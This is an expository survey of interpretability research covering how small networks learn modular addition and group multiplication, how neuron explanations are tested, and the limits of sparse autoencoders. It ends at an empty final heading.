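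Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's logit depends on $a-b$:

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the spread of correct logits among pairs with } b-a=d}{\text{spread of correct logits among all pairs}}$$

Here "spread" means standard deviation. The value of $q$ is 0 when pairs with the same difference always have the same logit. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat values up to about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher ones as typical of the Clock.

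Zhong and colleagues then trained one-layer networks that mixed ordinary and constant attention. The networks mostly learned the Clock when the share of ordinary attention was above a fairly sharp threshold, and the Pizza when it was below. The threshold was higher in wider networks, and they suggest that this is because width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention. At eight times the usual width, after several tries, they trained a network with fully ordinary attention that met both criteria for the Pizza (0.995 and 0.156), so ordinary attention doesn't guarantee the Clock.

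It is harder to say how common each algorithm is. The plots exclude every network whose embeddings did not form clean circles. These were about two thirds of the successful one-layer networks and around 90% of those with two to four layers. Most of the rest were clearly a Clock or a Pizza, but Zhong and colleagues did not report how many of each, and the split would depend on the mixtures of attention they chose to train. Some excluded networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The test for circles was strict, so it could also have excluded networks that used circles but mixed two frequencies in one principal component.

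### The MLP layer as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues showed what the Pizza's MLP layer computes mainly by running it on every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for why this computation works. They found that, in networks with constant attention, each neuron responds mostly to one frequency. Its input is a wave with some phase $\phi$ (a shift along the circle), and its output weights form a wave with phase $2\phi$. The neurons' phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

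Adding up the neurons at one frequency therefore approximates an integral over all phases:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under this curve. The input is the half angle and the output is the full angle because the output phase is twice the input phase. Reversing the sign of the cosine inside the ReLU does not change the integral, so it does not matter which side of the centre the average of two embeddings lands on.

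Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. They also used the formula to calculate an upper limit on the MLP layer's error without running every pair of inputs, which would not be possible with only a list of the outputs. They call a limit informative if it shows a relative error below 100%, so an informative limit supports the explanation but does not show that the explanation is precise.

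They also explain a puzzle about these networks. Taken as a whole, the logits of supposed Pizza networks look more like the Clock's, because each main frequency comes with a second circle at twice the frequency that compensates for nearly opposite pairs. Zhong and colleagues had already found these extra circles. Their formula for the score from an extra circle is

$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

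For 10 and 4 on the 12-hour clock, $w(a-b)$ is 180°, so this circle gives the right answer a score of 1, where the Pizza gives 0. In a made-up example where the network adds half of this score to the Pizza's, the right answer gets 0.5 for both 1 + 1 and 10 + 4, instead of 1 and 0. Zhong and colleagues thought the extra circles played little role in the final network, because removing them lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. But a circle can make the logits much more uniform without changing which answer scores highest. The Pizza formula's 99% fit was for one circle at a time, so it does not conflict with a more Clock-like total.

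### One strategy

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, the remainders from dividing a number by several smaller numbers can be enough to identify it. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a group, and only 10 is in both groups.

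A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors, but a frequency still sorts numbers into groups. At $k = 14$, the numbers 0, 8 and 16 are neighbours on the circle, which is why an answer wrong by 8 scored so well. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. They proved that if a first-layer neuron's input is the sum of one wave in $a$ and one wave in $b$ at the same frequency, the neuron fires only on such groups. Several frequencies together single out the answer.

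They also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. Their formula requires four frequencies at modulus 59 and eight at modulus 10,000 for a 50% chance that the right answer beats every other by a tenth of the maximum score. In experiments on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. At modulus 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn frequencies that divide it, as the theorem would suggest.

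The word "universal" in the title needs qualifying. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, rather than a logarithmic number. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this. A few networks learn only one frequency. Simple waves also fit the later layers of transformers less well, which contain terms that depend directly on $a+b$.

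The claim of a single algorithm may reflect a different use of the word "algorithm" rather than a discovery about the Clock and the Pizza. Earlier papers used the word for what happens at one frequency, whereas McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. They accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the waves at each frequency, and compare this with a search procedure that programmers can write using different data structures. Nanda and colleagues had already described much of the whole-network strategy, since the last step of their account is adding up waves that coincide only at the right answer.

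### One geometry

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made the stronger claim that the Clock and the Pizza are the same at a single frequency too. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to all first-layer neurons at one frequency. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed a disc, the shape associated with the Pizza. The neurons also fired most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which had been considered characteristic of the Pizza. They report similar results across hundreds of circuits.

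Their theorem explains why a disc is likely. If a neuron's two waves have the same phase $\phi$, its input is

$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi) = \cos\phi\,(\cos wa + \cos wb) - \sin\phi\,(\sin wa + \sin wb)$$

Every neuron at that frequency therefore depends on the same two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the embeddings. If the two phases are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. This happened in an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc as a flattened torus, so they count both shapes as one class, although this again depends on how broadly one defines "the same".

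They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". This counts mainly against the Clock as Zhong and colleagues defined it, in which attention finishes the multiplication before the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues said that attention and the MLP layer share the multiplication, and they found $\cos w(a+b)$ in the neurons' activations after the ReLU. A disc before the ReLU is compatible with both this account and their finding that two heads in the main network only passed on the sum of the embeddings.

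The disc does not remove the other differences either. A component can explain less than 1% of the variance in the neurons' inputs and still affect the output, and the two kinds of network did differ in their outputs. To find out whether such components matter, someone would have to remove everything outside the disc from a Clock network and check whether its distance irrelevance stays near 0.85.

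### Whether it is the same algorithm

The answer depends on what one compares.

| Compared | Clock and Pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | Same: both reach 100% accuracy |
| Strategy of the whole network | Same: a few frequencies whose waves add up at the right answer |
| Inputs to first-layer neurons at one frequency | Nearly the same: a disc |
| Effect of $a-b$ on the right answer's logit | Different: weak in the Clock, strong in the Pizza |
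| Role of attention | Different: it can multiply in the Clock but only adds in a Pizza with constant attention |

McCracken and colleagues relate their argument to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its parts physically carry this out. They place their shared algorithm at the first level. But any two networks that add correctly solve the same problem, even if one of them has memorized every pair. Their account is more specific than a statement of the problem, because it predicts how many frequencies a network will use, but less specific than an account of how the network computes each wave.

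The useful level of description depends on what someone wants to predict. The shared strategy is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network needs at a larger modulus. Predicting which pairs a network will get wrong if its embedding is damaged also requires knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza, since a Pizza fails on nearly opposite numbers and a Clock does not.

Recent papers still describe the result differently. In its account of grokking, *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the trigonometric algorithm as the one these networks learn and does not mention the Pizza. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that a single task has several solutions, and extends the Clock to modular multiplication. It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht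 and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B reusing one compact addition circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Researchers had expected the model to add months using its dedicated representations of months.

The claim that networks trained on modular addition learn the Clock has been *narrowed*. Many networks share the circles, the small set of frequencies and the final adding of waves. But Nanda and colleagues had tested only networks with ordinary attention, mostly of one size, and changing the attention or the width can change how a network combines the two numbers. The later claim that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms is *disputed*, partly over the evidence from inside the networks and partly over what counts as an algorithm.

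## Group multiplication and two rival accounts of the same networks

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. How a longer product is bracketed must not change the result. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Groups give researchers a family of related tasks for testing universality, and mathematicians understand their structure well. Even so, two teams that trained the same kind of network on the same groups reported different algorithms.

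### Permutations of three objects

The six ways to rearrange three objects form a group called S3. The notation 213 means the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 1 and 3 to itself. The product $ab$ of two permutations applies $b$ first, then $a$. If $a$ = 213 and $b$ = 321, then $b$ sends 1 to 3 and $a$ leaves 3 in place, so $ab$ sends 1 to 3. Working out the rest gives $ab$ = 312. The other order gives $ba$ = 231, so order matters, unlike in addition.

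A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. If the three objects that S3 permutes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix describes. This representation is irreducible, meaning that it does not split into smaller ones. S3 has two other irreducible representations, which assign a single number to each element. One assigns 1 to every element, and the other, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries.

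| Permutations | Effect on the triangle | Sign | Character of the 2×2 matrix | Objects left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 213, 321, 132 | Reflection | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 231, 312 | Rotation | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The permutations 123 and 213, which leave 3 in place, form a subgroup, because multiplying them only gives 123 or 213. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same element gives a coset. If that element is on the left, each coset here contains the permutations that send 3 to the same place, which can be 1, 2 or 3. If it is on the right, each coset contains the permutations that send the same object to 3.

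### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn to multiply group elements as follows.

1. The embeddings turn the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ of some representation $\rho$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ the score

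$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \chi_\rho(abc^{-1})$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the inverse of $c$ and $\chi_\rho$ is the character. If $c$ is right, $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, which has the highest possible character. In the S3 example, the right answer 312 scores 2, the three reflections score 0 and the other two permutations score −1. A network can use several representations and add up their scores. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm becomes the Clock.

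Their main network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and multiplied permutations of five objects. The group of these permutations, S5, has 120 elements and seven irreducible representations. They found evidence for two of these representations in the network, the sign and a "standard" one made of 4×4 matrices, the S5 counterpart of the triangle.

- The logits had a correlation of 0.77 with the standard character and 0.51 with the sign character, which together explained 84.8% of their variance.
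- The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly those that the entries of these matrices span.
- In the neurons assigned to the standard representation, terms for $\rho(a)$, $\rho(b)$ and $\rho(ab)$ explained 88% of the variance. A change of basis recovered the matrices $\rho(ab)$ almost exactly.
- Removing the standard $\rho(ab)$ from the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 of a uniform guess. Removing $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ had no effect.

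These tests leave out the hardest step, which is multiplying matrices with ReLU neurons that add their inputs. The only case for which Chughtai and colleagues showed explicitly how this could work is the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two versions of universality. Under the strong version, all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under the weak version, the models share underlying principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

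They trained 50 networks on S5 with the same data and architecture, changing only the random seed. Most learned the sign and standard representations, some learned others, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The networks also differed in how many representations they learned and in what order. This variation is good evidence against strong universality.

To test weak universality, they analysed networks trained on seven groups, with and without attention, using four seeds each. The matrices of a few representations explained nearly all the variance in the embeddings of every kind of network, and removing the predicted terms ruined performance. They concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm with different representations, a conclusion that depends on the strength of the evidence for that algorithm.

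### Checking where objects go

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. They found that each input's contribution to a neuron before the ReLU took only a few distinct values, and that permutations in the same coset of some subgroup had nearly the same value. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6. For over 99% of neurons, they found a subgroup for which grouping the permutations by coset reduced the variance, and for most of these neurons almost no variance remained within the cosets.

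A version of their circuit for S3 shows how this can solve the task. In it, one neuron tests whether $ab$ sends 1 to 3.

| Object that $a$ sends to 3 | Contribution of $a$ | Place where $b$ sends 1 | Contribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

The contributions cancel exactly when $b$ sends 1 to a place that $a$ sends to 3. For $a$ = 213 and $b$ = 321, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0, and $ab$ = 312 sends 1 to 3. If the sum is not zero, $ab$ sends 1 somewhere else. The ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects them. When either neuron fires, the output weights favour answers that do not send 1 to 3. Nine such tests, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any permutation in S3, and S5 needs 25.

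### Evidence that fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits a coset account equally well. Suppose a network only counts how many objects $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. This is the number of objects that $abc^{-1}$ leaves in place. In S3, it is 3 when $c$ is the right answer, 1 when $abc^{-1}$ is a reflection and 0 when it is a rotation. Subtracting 1 gives 2, 0 and −1, the characters in the first table. Logits that follow a character can therefore come from a network that never multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues also proved a more general link between counting cosets and characters.

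Recovering the matrices from the neurons is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the 3×3 matrix for a permutation of three objects, the entry for "sends 1 to 3" is 1 if the permutation does so and 0 if it does not. The triangle's 2×2 matrix is this matrix without the one direction that no permutation changes. The matrix entries and the coset tests therefore contain the same information in different coordinates, so removing $\rho(ab)$ from the activations would also remove the results of the coset tests.

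Some observations favour cosets over matrix multiplication. An arbitrary combination of matrix entries could take up to 120 different values on S5, and the matrix algorithm doesn't explain why a neuron's inputs take so few. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for neurons whose subgroups were relabelled copies of each other, even though these often share a representation. Networks also used the same type of subgroup with different representations in different runs. The circuits behaved the same way, but the matrix algorithm would treat them as different.

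The coset account is also incomplete. Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron used only one representation, when a function that is constant on cosets usually combines several.

They also made some changes to the networks that should break a coset circuit and others that should leave it intact, and the results matched their predictions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so a coset circuit is impossible. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks in each case.

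| Change to the network | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues had singled out the large drop in loss from the last change as something the matrix algorithm does not predict. But the same change also lowered the loss for addition modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045. The interventions could have disproved the coset account, but passing them is little evidence for it. Stander and colleagues had criticized the earlier work for relying on evidence that fits more than one algorithm, and their own causal tests had the same weakness.

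### One account of both patterns

Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both the single representations and the cosets. They call it a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that each matrix of a representation only rearranges. The corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for S3, because every rotation or reflection in the group moves each corner to a corner.

Each neuron has a pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$ from the ρ-set, and all neurons in a circuit share a fixed direction $v$. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the neuron's activation is

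$$\text{ReLU}\big[\,b \cdot \rho(x)v - v \cdot \rho(y)b'\,\big]$$

and it changes the logit of answer $z$ by this activation times $-\,b \cdot \rho(z)b'$. The first term inside the brackets equals $\rho(x^{-1})b \cdot v$. Since $\rho(x^{-1})b$ is always one of the corners, the term takes at most three values in S3, and permutations that give the same corner form a coset. The term is also a combination of the entries of a single representation's matrices. Both teams had therefore described the neurons correctly. Wu and colleagues proved that a function has both properties if and only if it has this form.

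If $xy$ sends corner $b'$ to corner $b$, the two terms cancel and the neuron stays silent. Otherwise it may fire, and it then lowers the logits of answers that do send $b'$ to $b$. A full circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors. Adding them up and relabelling the corners gives

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b \cdot \rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\,\text{ReLU}\big[v \cdot (b - b')\big]$$

The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity when $z = xy$. The circuit therefore produces the same scores for every pair of inputs, apart from relabelling the answers. In S3, if the corners are evenly spaced along $v$ and the right answer's score is set to 1, two wrong answers score 0.25 and the other three score −0.5. The formula also explains the absolute-value result, because a ReLU is half its input plus half the input's absolute value. The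 linear terms cancel in the sum, so switching to the absolute value doubles the signal.

The new account also explains a result from the 50 seeds that surprised Chughtai and colleagues. S5 has two representations made of 4×4 matrices, and networks learned one much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the common one and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 and 100 neurons respectively. The six-dimensional representation, which no network learned, would need 400. The pattern isn't exact, because some networks with only 128 neurons learned a five-dimensional representation that would need 144, so they must have used an incomplete circuit.

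### Proofs as tests of an explanation

Wu and colleagues then tested explanations by trying to prove that a network is accurate. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of S5 elements gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but a correct explanation should reduce the computation needed to prove accuracy. They wrote programs called verifiers, which take the network's weights and an explanation and return a lower bound on accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only lower it.

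1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealized network. With a ρ-set circuit, one pair of inputs is enough, because all pairs behave alike.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate a limit on how much the differences between the real and idealized weights could reduce this margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get those right.

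For example, if the margin is 10 and the limit for a pair is 7, the real network's answer is certainly right. If the limit is 12, the network may still be right, but the explanation doesn't guarantee it.

They trained 100 networks on S5, all with an actual accuracy of about 100%.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | |
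| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, only the 55 networks that fit | 91.7% | |

The ρ-set bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. On inspection, 45 networks did not fit the explanation. In some of them the direction $v$ varied between neurons, and in others the circuit lacked some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues did not report a separate verifier for the matrix algorithm, which leaves the ReLU step unexplained, but they said they could not get useful bounds from either earlier explanation alone.

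The 0% for cosets does not show that the account is false, because Stander and colleagues had not specified exactly what values the neurons should take, and the verifier had to use the worst case for everything they left open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been stricter than necessary, since turning an informal explanation into a proof involves judgment. A high bound is much better evidence than a low one, but only about accuracy. Wu and colleagues' attempts to bound the loss in a similar way gave nothing useful.

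The method also showed where their own account fell short. Every network they examined had both neuron patterns, so checking individual neurons would have suggested that they understood them all. The failed proofs led them to the networks whose neurons combine differently. The explanation did worse on other groups, failing to fit 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

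*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives proofs of how representations emerge as a network learns to multiply group elements. Such results can explain why networks learn some representations rather than others, but the dispute was about how trained neurons combine them.

Both the matrix algorithm and the coset account have been reinterpreted. The logits do follow characters and the neurons do respond to cosets, but ρ-sets explain both observations, and the evidence that the networks multiply full matrices no longer holds. Weak universality remains plausible for the properties of single neurons, which recur across networks and groups. It is unknown whether all the networks combine those neurons in the same way, because the best explanation covers only about half of the networks trained on S5.

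## Sparse autoencoder features as the units of a model

Mathematicians already knew what parts a network might use to multiply permutations, but nobody has a list of the parts a language model might use, so researchers first have to work out what they are. The obvious candidates are the neurons. To interpret a neuron, researchers usually run many texts through the model and read the ones that activate it most. If those texts have something in common, they conclude that the neuron detects it.

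### Reading neurons from their best examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, compared the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT's last layer across different datasets. For neuron 221, the top sentences among Quora questions asked what particular songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each dataset suggested a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations were unrelated.

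To find out how common this is, the researchers looked at sets of ten sentences, knowing which dataset each set came from but not whether it was random or from the top of some ranking.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

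Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron most is no evidence that the neuron is special. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from one small part of a dataset's region, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction represents a concept. Some directions track a concept across a whole dataset. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer in the Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 rose. But such trends often held in only one dataset, so the researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several.

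In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to automatically explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from texts that activated it, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), so the OpenAI team did not present most of the explanations as good. The team did say that an explanation scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

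Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of GPT-4's neuron explanations with scores of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of neurons reached. They had another model list phrases that each explanation covers and put them into sentences, and they searched a large corpus for phrases that activate each neuron. The neurons responded to 64% of the phrases their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron that supposedly detected days of the week did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence. Explanations assigned to random neurons did far worse, so GPT-4's explanations were informative.

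The original score missed these errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, the five with the highest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%.

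Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons for the concepts in their explanations. Given "The capital of Canada is", for instance, the model should answer with a different capital if the neurons for locations take their values from a prompt about another country. Swapping the neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the right concept worked about as well as swapping random ones, except for numbers. A simpler choice, the neurons whose activity best tracked the relevant words in the test inputs, worked far better. No single neuron changed the answer on any task. (Knowledge neurons, by contrast, are small groups that researchers selected for their effect on an answer.)

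The claim about neuron explanations has been *narrowed*. The best explanations describe what activates a neuron most strongly, which is all that the 0.8 threshold was meant to show, but they often don't describe the rest of its activity or its effect on the output.

### Superposition

A likely reason for the failure is that neurons are the wrong units. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks.

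Two neurons can represent three features if the features point in directions 120° apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation then depends on all three features and has no simple meaning. When only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its projection is 1 on A's direction and −0.5 on the other two, so a ReLU recovers A alone. When A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, they cancel and the activation is (0, 0). The scheme works only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for language, since most concepts are absent from most sentences.

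A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions. It is a small network that turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$ of mostly zeros, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and each latent has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The number of latents is the dictionary size. Training minimizes

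$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $S$ is a penalty for using many latents. In the original version, $S$ is the sum of the latents' activations, and every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ has length 1. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Researchers label the latents afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate them or by asking a language model to do it.

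In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer. Anthropic, where they worked, said in its summary of the paper that they had decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. It claimed "evidence that there are better units of analysis than individual neurons", and a path towards breaking networks into parts that people can understand. The researchers also conjectured that a large enough dictionary might find a set of "true features".

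*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Simon Willison's note on the paper reports millions of understandable features, including one for sycophantic praise. The paper also gave evidence that a dictionary can leave things out, since a larger one had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Neither paper claimed to have a complete list of a model's features. Later tests concern the conjecture that such a list is achievable and the assumption that a clear label correctly describes what a latent does.

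### Latents that stay silent

Bricken and colleagues had already seen features split. A latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a similar case in Gemma 2-2B, where one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with "L". Splitting does little harm, because a researcher can find both parts and add them together.

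They also found a more troublesome effect, which they call feature absorption. One latent in Gemma 2-2B seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A different latent, which responded to variants of the word "short", activated instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it added roughly the same "starts with S" signal to the residual stream.

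Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. The ablation no longer had a significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction. The model still encoded the fact that "short" starts with S, but the latent labeled "starts with S" did not reflect it.

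The penalty in the loss explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" produces their sum. An SAE can rebuild this sum exactly in two ways.

| | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each direction | 2 | 0 | 2λ |
| One latent for the combined direction | 1 | 0 | 1.41λ |

Training rewards sparsity, so it favours representing "short" with one active latent instead of two, and the "starts with S" latent learns not to fire on that word. The same reduction is possible whenever one feature always occurs with another.

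Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with exactly four latents on data made from four artificial features whose directions they knew. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent did not activate whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. Since the SAE had the right number of latents and the data contained only those four features, the training objective caused the error.

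In language models, they counted an absorption when all the main latents for a letter were inactive on a token, a linear probe still classified it correctly, and one other latent had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they think the measure undercounts because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. They tested only first-letter features, but the argument about the sparsity penalty applies to any feature that implies another.

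Reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly would not reveal these misses. Every text that strongly activates the "starts with S" latent may contain a word starting with S, even though the latent fails to activate on "short". Anyone who uses a latent to monitor a model, for instance for deception, needs to know how often it misses.

### No dictionary of the right size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested the conjecture about true features more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. The last column gives the loss recovered when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, with mean ablation as the baseline.

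| Dictionary size | Latents active per token | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 94.9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

Larger SAEs reconstruct a model's activations better, but this could be because they contain new features or because they describe the old ones more finely. To tell which, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. They took a drop in reconstruction error to mean that the latent added missing information, and a rise to mean that it duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Whether a latent helped depended largely on how similar its direction was to the closest one in the smaller SAE, so they used a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the dividing line.

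By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE's reconstructions were considerably worse on inputs where that latent was active, which shows that small dictionaries are incomplete.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although the network has only six features.

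To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their large SAEs. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of the parts to pick the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained on the model itself.

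The parts explained only 55.47% of the variance in the directions of the large SAE's latents. The breakdown also doesn't show that GPT-2 treats Einstein as a combination, since a later layer could still read that direction as one unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

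### Clear labels from random networks

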